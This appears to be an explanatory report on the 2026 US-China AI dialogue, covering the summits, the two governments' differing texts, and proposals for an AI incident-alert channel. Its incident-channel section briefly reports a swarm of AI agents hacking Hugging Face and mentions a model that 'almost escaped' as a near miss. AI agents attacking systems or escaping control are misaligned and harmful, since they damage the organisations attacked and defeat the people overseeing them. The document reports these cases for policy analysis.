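# Trump, Xi and trusted AI: the US-China talks on AI safety and the prospects for shared standards

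## What trusted AI means, and how the two governments first came to discuss AI

The United States and China have the two most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and since 2023 their governments have tried, with long gaps, to discuss the technology's risks. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to reopen official talks, and in September they set up a standing channel for them. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the American title does not limit the talks to machines smarter than people.

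Diplomats call meetings of serving officials "track one" and parallel meetings of scholars, former officials and company staff "track two". Track two participants try out ideas that their governments remain free to disown.

Much of the commentary on these talks is about trust, but the word is ambiguous. It can refer to whether Washington can trust Beijing or to whether anyone has good grounds to rely on a particular AI system. The second question is probably easier to answer.

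### Trusting a government and trusting evidence

Somebody in Ohio can judge the safety of a Korean car without having a view on the South Korean government, or even on the manufacturer's honesty. A laboratory has crashed the same model into a barrier at a set speed, with dummies in the seats, and published what happened to the dummies. The buyer can rely on the results because the laboratory fixed the procedure beforehand and does not sell cars.

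Evidence of this kind is called assurance. It may be test results, audits or documents, and it lets an outsider rely on a claim about a system without taking the maker's word for it. An assurance standard is an agreed rule for what evidence a claim needs, how to produce it, and who checks it. For an AI model, the claim might be that it will not help a stranger make a biological weapon. Much of the evidence would then come from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

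An American official who believes nothing Beijing says about its intentions could still use a test result on a Chinese model, given some way to confirm that the testers followed the agreed procedure and tested the same model the company released. The official would still have to trust the testers and their records, but that takes far less trust than believing a rival government. This trust is also easy to lose, because if the laboratory answers to Beijing, the official is again relying on Beijing's word.

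In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) compares AI tests to car crash tests and notes the limits of the comparison. AI tests in both countries are "nascent, largely nonstandardized, and technically complex", and models, unlike cars, change after release because developers update them and users discover new abilities in them. While a crash test result holds for every car of that design, an AI evaluation strictly holds only for one version of a model on the day of the test.

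Even so, the two governments may have only evidence to rely on. R. David Edelman, a former US official, has spent seven years in a track-two dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he said the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust, and that the governments do not trust each other on these issues either. If he is right, any scheme that requires each government to believe the other is unlikely to succeed.

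### The phrase and its rivals

The phrase "trusted AI", as used in connection with these talks, goes back to the Boston Global Forum, a non-profit organisation with a programme called AI World Society (AIWS). On 18 May 2026, three days after Trump left Beijing, the Forum responded to the summit with a short text issuing a "call for trusted AI". The Forum's *From AI Power to AI Wisdom* (2026) argues that competition in chips and models needs a counterweight, which it calls "Trust Infrastructure". This includes transparency, provenance (a record of where something came from), human command, independent auditing and two of the Forum's own schemes, the AIWS Trust Rating and the AIWS Trusted Order.

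Some of this, such as independent auditing, is assurance in the sense above. But the text sets no test or pass mark, names no auditor, and mentions no endorsement from either government. The vocabulary also predates the summit. In March, the Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Trust Architecture* (2026) had already argued that trust must turn from a slogan into standards and measurement.

The Boston Global Forum has described its trust infrastructure as a way to coordinate "across democratic allies", who would share a language for evaluation, governance and procurement. China is not one of those allies, and a rating they design for one another would be hard to offer Beijing as common ground. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, set out the likely Chinese objection in May 2026. Cai welcomed exchanges on evaluation methods but wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively"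 into frameworks that the US alone defines, as translated by the newsletter aisafetychina in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Each government has its own terms for trusted AI. In US standards work, chiefly at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department, "trustworthy AI" means systems that are, among other things, reliable, safe, secure and accountable. American officials used similar language at the first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, where they stressed that AI must be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024).

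Chinese policy texts often call for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". In Geneva, the Chinese side instead used the phrase "beneficial, safe, and fair", as translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

These lists overlap on safety, though less than the English suggests, since Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The other terms differ in meaning. "Trustworthy" describes a property of the system, which a tester can at least try to measure, whereas "trusted" describes people's attitude toward the system, which may not deserve their trust. "Controllable" does not specify who has control. "Fair" may well have meant fairness between countries as much as fairness to users, since the delegation that used the word also protested against American restrictions in the same meeting.

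Neither government seems to have used the term "trusted AI" for the talks. It appears in neither side's account of Geneva, nor in China's confirmation of the new dialogue in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), where a Foreign Ministry spokesman talked about promoting the development of AI and improving its governance. The White House used the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used similar language, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described a dialogue on "superintelligence" that would include sharing testing methods, which is a form of assurance even if it isn't called that.

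### Woodside, November 2023

The US and Chinese presidents first agreed to hold talks on AI in November 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi at Woodside, a town south of San Francisco. Each side then published its own account of the meeting, called a readout, and the two differed slightly. The White House wrote that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, wrote more guardedly of establishing a dialogue.

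Biden wanted to "get our experts together", but before the talks began, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* pointed out that there was no wide agreement, between the countries or even within them, on which problem the experts should discuss. Without common objectives, the think tank warned, the two governments might create one more forum for a "ritual airing of grievances".

Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, believes the Chinese leaders meant what they agreed to. In an interview for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he recalled that Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi seemed to accept in private that AI required some form of cooperation. But their sense of urgency was "considerably lower than ours", and they expected a long process.

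### Geneva, May 2024

Six months later, on 14 May 2024, the two delegations met in Geneva for what turned out to be the only round of talks. The official accounts name the same participants but emphasize different issues.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's North American and Oceanian department |
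| Others present | Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department | Ministries for science and for industry, the state economic planner, the internet regulator, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| What AI should be | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Beneficial, safe, and fair" |
| Where rules should come from | A "global consensus" | A global framework, with the United Nations in the lead |
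| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | US restrictions on China's AI sector |

Washington did not explain what misuse it meant, Keaten and Chan (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, though they did describe China's digital surveillance system, which has an AI component. Beijing's grievance is easier to identify, because the Commerce Department had limited sales to China of the advanced chips that AI needs (export controls), and Biden had signed an order in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. How strong the protest sounds depends a little on the translation. Geopolitechs has the Chinese side objecting to "restrictions and pressure", while CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), on the Chinese government's English site, has "restrictions and repression".

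Both sides called the meeting constructive, but it seems to have gone worse in private. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports, based on similar accounts from four attendees, that the Americans arrived with high hopes, that the Chinese delegation dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic, and that the conversation soon turned to export controls. The meeting produced no joint statement or common project.

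The usual explanation is that the two governments sent mismatched delegations. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also blame the pairing of a technical delegation with a political one.

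China's delegation to the 2024 talks included its science ministry, its industry ministry and the regulator that writes its binding AI rules, while the American list appears to consist of policy departments. The delegations differed more clearly in who led them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America ran the Chinese side, with the technical bodies in support. It infers that Beijing treated the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas the Americans wanted a specialised channel on AI risk. Ryan Hass, a China scholar at Brookings and former official, blames poor preparation. He called the 2024 effort "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast because the two sides had not aligned their agendas beforehand.

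Accounts also differ on whether the Chinese officials meant it when they dismissed the extreme risks. Sullivan thinks they did. Beijing was concentrating on using AI across its economy, he believes, so talk of machines escaping control sounded abstract and not very relevant, and American proposals for limits looked like a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts that China was ever so uninterested in the most powerful systems or so ignorant of their dangers. He thinks China trails the United States because it lacks computing power, not by strategic choice. New evidence of danger could change sincere indifference, but if the indifference was partly a bargaining position, the chips would come up again in later talks however good the evidence was.

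### Why there was no second round

The two governments were still discussing AI when Sullivan and Wang Yi met near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) lists AI safety and risk among the subjects discussed but does not mention a second round, and neither side named a date for one.

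The bad meeting in Geneva cannot be the whole explanation, since Beijing was still announcing a follow-up three months later. The timing of the American election probably mattered more. Biden and Xi met once more, in Peru in November 2024, and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but by then Trump had won the election. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but "they didn't seem particularly interested". Geopolitechs also describes the new administration as lukewarm, and says its dealings with China on AI centred on chips and computing power.

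The general state of relations can't have helped. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that nobody could fully separate talks on AI from the rest of the relationship, which in 2025 was largely a trade conflict. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, their first meeting in person since 2019. Trade dominated the meeting, which produced a truce that suspended some of the tariffs and export restrictions on both sides. The meeting did not restart the AI talks. According to aisafetychina, the governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years, from May 2024 to May 2026.

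People outside government continued to call for talks. A few weeks after Busan, Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argued that neither country could fully address the risks of AI alone. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, made a similar plea in January. The same month, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos for a return to official talks. In the spring, ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing, the two governments quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel, according to officials interviewed for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had announced in April 2026, prompted these discussions. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software.

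When the two governments returned to AI, economic officials took the lead. On the American side, the Treasury, under Bessent, took over from the National Security Council and the State Department, which had jointly led in Geneva. Bessent's usual counterpart on economic questions is Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also runs the office of the Communist Party's commission on financial and economic affairs. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan judged him the most logical partner for the AI talks too. Less prominent bodies handle the technical work on testing. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models and works with the companies that make them. In China, a standards committee known as TC260, which sits under the internet regulator, drafts technical standards for AI safety and security.

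## The 2026 talks: who meets, what was agreed and what was not

In 2026 the two governments have discussed AI mostly through officials who mainly handle trade. Bessent and He Lifeng discuss it during tariff negotiations, Trump and Xi approve the results when they meet, and each government then publishes its own account. Outsiders have to compare the two accounts, and sometimes a television interview, to find out what the governments agreed.

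The trade teams discussed AI in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. The presidents met in Washington on 24 September, and the governments published separate lists of outcomes on the 25th and 26th.

The Treasury is an odd choice to lead the talks, since the government's model testers work at CAISI, in the Commerce Department. It probably leads because Bessent already had a working channel to He. The choice predates the first summit. Fudan University's preview of Trump's trip to Beijing cited a Wall Street Journal report of 6 May that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue, with Bessent in charge on the American side. Both governments also worry about AI-assisted attacks on financial systems, according to Quartz (2026), which is closer to the Treasury's usual work.

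Under this arrangement, Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents but little technical knowledge of their own. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the next round would face a practical obstacle even if mistrust disappeared, because neither government has an institution that combines the ability to evaluate models with security authority, diplomatic coordination and access to the top leadership. To compare testing methods in any detail, Bessent and He would have to bring in people from agencies they don't run.

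In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Communist Party. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst they quoted, thought sending someone so senior would help only if both sides also brought "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise".

### Why Mythos made the talks urgent

Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the effort to restart the talks.

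Unknown vulnerabilities are valuable to attackers because nobody has fixed them yet, so a model that can find many of them helps whoever uses it first. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their own systems. By July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

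Beijing therefore had to consider attacks by a kind of model that its own defenders could not use. Washington worried instead that the ability to carry out such attacks would spread. During the Beijing trip, Bessent told CNBC that Mythos was a "step function jump", meaning a sudden rise in ability, and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. In the interview, transcribed by Geopolitechs, he said the two "A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep such models away from "non-state actors". Criminals and terrorists are a convenient first subject because each government can treat them as a threat without accusing the other.

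But Chinese institutions were never likely to be given a strong American model to use for defence, though that was the obvious remedy. MacCarthy and Schonander grant that it might be useful but want it kept off the agenda because it is, in Triolo's phrase, "politically radioactive" in the United States.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Within a month of agreeing to talk to China about AI risks, the United States had applied export controls to AI models as well as to chips, which makes it harder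 to discuss the safety of models without discussing who may use them.

### Beijing, 13–15 May

The presidents agreed in Beijing only to hold talks on AI. The statement China published on 19 May contains only an agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments, although some news aggregators have since described a signed AI pact.

At first, only Beijing officially confirmed even that much. The White House published its list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on 17 May, but Geopolitechs noted two days later that the White House had still not formally announced an AI dialogue. Trump gave the American confirmation on Fox News. Asked whether the two countries might adopt guardrails for AI, he replied, "That could be. We talked about it." He said guardrails were hard to propose while the countries were competing, then added that "we want to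 have some guardrails".

Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the trip, along with those on trade and investment, aisafetychina reported. A protocol is a set of agreed procedures, so his term implies more than Beijing's term, dialogue, which only requires people to meet.

The rest of the summit left similar gaps. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' readouts and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine of "strategic stability", and they meant different things by stability.

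Little happened in public for the next two months. On 21 July Reuters reported that the governments planned to hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The talks would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

A week later Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to top the agenda along with intellectual property protection. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest in talks to a fear of losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference that month. Trump had told Fox in May that the United States was ahead "by a lot", so each side could tell its public that the other needed the talks more.

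Quartz reported that the US government was also considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most capable systems.

### An exchange or a negotiation?

Since Beijing had settled only that talks would take place, people outside government spent the summer arguing about what they should be. Writing for Brookings in July, MacCarthy and Schonander made the case for modesty. They want a standing exchange between technical experts from government agencies, who would meet often and tell each other how they identify and reduce a few specific risks. Their starting list has three:

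- models that help with cyberattacks
- models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use
- unreliable models, whose invented facts, faulty code or bad advice could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure

For each risk, the experts would compare their safeguards and how they test a model before release, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. Neither side would have to do anything in return. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the word "parallel" for this approach from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank. Each government acts for its own reasons and keeps the other informed. The two might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happens.

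Their model is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. They argue that neither country made its policy conditional on the other's. The diplomats negotiated only when and where to make the statement.

Much of the proposal is about what the talks should leave out. Export controls and any effort to write international rules would be handled separately. The experts could discuss how to secure open models, which users can modify without the developer's knowledge, but the United States should not press China to stop releasing them. Almost all Chinese models are open, so Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. The pressure would also conflict with US policy, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models.

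Others want commitments but disagree about what to offer in return. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He would tighten chip controls and keep them out of the talks. According to Domino Theory, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism with red lines for such things as AI-enabled cyber operations, military escalation and the theft of models. His plan stops short of arms control, but MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is more than the next phase could deliver.

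The Brookings design has a clear advantage because it keeps the exchange separate from bargaining. If a test method counts as a concession, each side has a reason to withhold it until it gets something in return, and in Geneva the conversation had already shifted quickly from risk to chips. The design doesn't remove the fear of teaching a rival something useful.

The weakness of the Brookings plan is that information changes what a government does only where the government already wants to act. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals to have a model that can break into banks, so each would probably use a better safeguard if it learned of one. But a country that delays a powerful model alone puts itself at a disadvantage, so its government might accept a delay only if its rival did the same. Parallel action cannot ensure that both delay. Someone who thinks the race itself is the main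 danger will therefore find the plan too small, while someone mainly worried about misuse by third parties can reasonably think it is enough for now.

MacCarthy and Schonander are open to red lines, but only after a period of confidence-building. Advocates of binding limits have to explain how each country would check that the other was complying.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University, also argued for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao found the long gap in official talks remarkable at a time when incidents involving frontier systems were multiplying.

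### New York and Washington, September

The trade teams finished their New York round on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their exchanges on AI as "candid, in-depth and constructive". In diplomatic language, "candid" usually means the two sides disagreed. Berkowitz reported that Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents.

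Trump then lowered expectations, writing on the morning of the summit that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the remark from Bloomberg.

Xi's position differed slightly. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet, published the Chinese account of what the leaders said on 24 September. In this account, Xi told Trump that the two countries could both compete and cooperate, and that each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other. He proposed continuing the AI dialogue, working together to prevent misuse and keeping the technology under human control. The account also says Trump agreed that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking.

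The remark about guarding against each other was presumably aimed at chip controls, among other things. Trump's promise to leave AI where it was is compatible with the later agreement to talk, since that agreement puts no limit on any company.

### The two September texts

The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight on Friday 25 September. The next day, the Chinese government released its own list, which Xinhua printed in full as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares the Chinese list with the American wording as quoted and summarised in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026).

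| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the AI talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
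| Word for the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such item; the text has "AI" throughout |
| Overall relationship | "Strategic stability", based on respect, fairness and reciprocity | The same formula |
| Tariffs | Consensus on recommendations for $30 billion of goods in each direction | A $30 billion reciprocal reduction, and an extension of the trade outcomes reached in Kuala Lumpur |
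| Trade and investment bodies | A Board of Trade and a Board of Investment | A Board of Trade "and other mechanisms" |
| Coal and critical minerals | Chinese imports of at least 10 million tons of US coal in both 2027 and 2028; further work on mineral shortages | Not listed |
| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop one |
| International waterways | No country may charge tolls | The same |

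The remaining Chinese items cover mutual support for the two autumn summits, the wartime alliance, drug enforcement and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. According to the closing paragraph, the two militaries want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication soon.

The texts match so closely on AI, apart from the name, that the two sides must have negotiated the wording. The dialogue and the channel are the firmest results of the year because both governments have publicly committed to them in nearly the same words.

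Neither government, however, said who would lead the dialogue, how often it would meet or what would count as an incident. Some press reports went beyond the official wording. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) used the word "safety" in its headline, though the word appears in neither official passage, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the channel to a nuclear hotline.

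The result is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander wanted, an exchange of views with no obligations. The incident channel resembles part of Triolo's crisis mechanism, but without the red lines. The governments departed from the Brookings plan in two ways. They added "benefits" to the agenda, which may allow Beijing to bring up its access to technology. They also left the preparation to tariff negotiators, so keeping the talks separate from trade, as MacCarthy and Schonander hoped, depends on those officials' self-restraint.

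The texts conflict outright on one point, the name of the technology. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Asked about this, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said Beijing respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The reply was polite but did not adopt the term. The disagreement is harmless in itself, but the White House had just listed the term as agreed, and a similar misunderstanding about what counts as an incident would matter more.

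The difference between "by November" and "in November" also seems small, but Sputnik translated the American phrase into Chinese as "before November". By that wording, a meeting at the Shenzhen summit would have been late. Both governments also referred to the "next" exchange ("the next round" in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026)). They apparently regarded the September discussions as the first, although neither published an account of what the officials in New York said about AI.

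Within days, Trump told reporters that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. On the same date, 29 September, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump's remark did not cancel the dialogue, but it suggested that he saw it only as a place to talk.

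### Shenzhen, 19 November

The Straits Times reported Bessent's remark about sharing testing methods, which he made in a speech on 10 November, nine days before the presidents met again. The remark remains the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. Neither September text mentions testing, and so far only the American side has described such sharing as a joint project. If Beijing agrees, sharing methods would give the talks their first concrete task, one close to the Brookings proposal.

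The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They held hands and briefly hugged, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips.

The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Xinhua kept the American term "super intelligence" when reporting Trump but used its own term for Xi.

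These are statements by each leader. The only new agreement in the readout is to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, and Xinhua did not say whether AI would be part of it.

The American account comes largely from television. A White House release from the same day, *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), promotes an interview that Trump gave Fox News in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which he called very important. Xinhua's account, however, includes only a general remark by Xi about human control.

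Reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI also come from an interview. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump as telling NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," and then that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo is an aggregator that converts its sums into yen, so the English may be a translation of a translation, and the exact words may not be Trump's.

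Even taken literally, Trump's remark described an opinion that he and Xi shared, although the headline called it an agreement. Xinhua's readout does not contain the phrase, and no one has said what a minimum guardrail would require a company or a government to do. On the same day, Trump told the other APEC leaders that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He may have in mind a very light guardrail, or one that each country would adopt separately.

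### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a formal session. Neither Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's CNBC interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), mentions one. Nor does either give a delegation, meeting date or result for the AI dialogue.

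The exchange may have been the presidents' own conversation. In a report The Korea Times carried in September, the South Korean news agency Yonhap guessed that the American phrase referred to the expected meeting in Shenzhen. A conversation between the presidents would satisfy the Chinese text, which requires only that an exchange occur in November. It would not be the meeting of experts that MacCarthy and Schonander had in mind, because two presidents with a full agenda cannot compare testing methods. Alternatively, officials may have met without announcing it, or the exchange may have been delayed.

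The Board of Trade, which the presidents set up in May to manage commerce in non-sensitive goods, held its first meeting on 13 November, according to BigGo Finance. It has a defined task, covering a list of goods worth $30 billion on each side. The two governments have named a subject for the AI dialogue but have not disclosed a work programme.

### Preparing for Miami

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs will probably take up much of the meeting. According to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, the final decision on the tariff cuts, and apparently on the future of the trade truce, is due there. The report mentions no AI item for the summit.

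Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to test the improved relationship. All of these could affect the AI talks, since the same two officials prepare them. Bessent said after Shenzhen that he was approaching the last summit of the year with "a very realistic point of view".

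## The incident channel: how a warning would pass between the governments

Most of the public detail about the incident channel comes from Bessent. The September texts give it one sentence each, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) adds nothing about how it would operate. On 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented it as a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty.

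In his speech of 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models", apparently meaning those of the country sending the alert. The quoted phrase comes from the summary in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

Chinese officials have said less. On 24 September, two days before Beijing confirmed the channel, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether China had agreed to an emergency line. Guo pointed to China's earlier statement on the trade talks and suggested putting specific questions to the "competent department", without naming it, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026).

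For a warning to get through, a company or agency has to notice an incident and tell its government. An official then has to judge it serious enough to report, and the other side has to recognise the message as genuine and answer it. Neither government has published rules for any of this. The most detailed public design is a provisional one that Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out after the May summit in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They propose a voluntary line between civilian agencies that would carry technical facts and create no enforceable commitments.

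### From the company to its government

Companies will usually notice an incident first, because they run the models and keep the logs. Lim and Kok mention that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. A government agency would have had little chance of seeing the attack begin.

Neither September text requires companies to report anything, and Lim and Kok list the lack of a private-sector role among the scheme's gaps. The US government may have wanted to fill that gap. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the New York talks that the American side would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The same month, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), OpenAI called for "secure channels of communication" between governments and the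 operators of critical infrastructure, a wider network than a line between the two governments.

In the United States, the obvious place for a company to report is CAISI, which already has agreements to test the major laboratories' models before release. CAISI is also responsible under the AI Action Plan for setting standards for responding to AI incidents. The companies also share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to a presentation NIST published, so a warning could circulate among competitors without reaching an official.

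*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries for lessons that the United States could apply to AI. It discusses, among other choices, whether a regulator should run the system and whether companies should report near misses. Both choices would affect which incidents one government could warn the other about. A company may hesitate to report incidents to an agency that can punish it, and if it reports only actual damage, its government will not learn about near misses, such as a model that almost escaped.

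Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. They would start building the channel anyway, because it will take time and the risks are growing quickly. This seems right, as long as nobody expects the channel to detect incidents, since it can carry only what officials already know.

### Who decides, and what counts as serious

In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no published threshold or follow-up procedure, and neither government had named the people who would run the channel. Many agencies could run it. Asia Society lists nine American bodies with something to contribute on frontier AI, from CAISI and the National Security Agency to the Treasury. A June 2026 executive order started work on a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but companies take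 part voluntarily. China divides responsibility among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army.

Elmgren and Koh would put the State Department in charge of the American end, with CAISI as its technical arm. For the Chinese end, they suggest the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that oversees security assessments of models before release. The regulator could also lead alone, which would bring in technical staff sooner. These arrangements would take the channel, or at least daily control of it, away from the economic officials who negotiated it.

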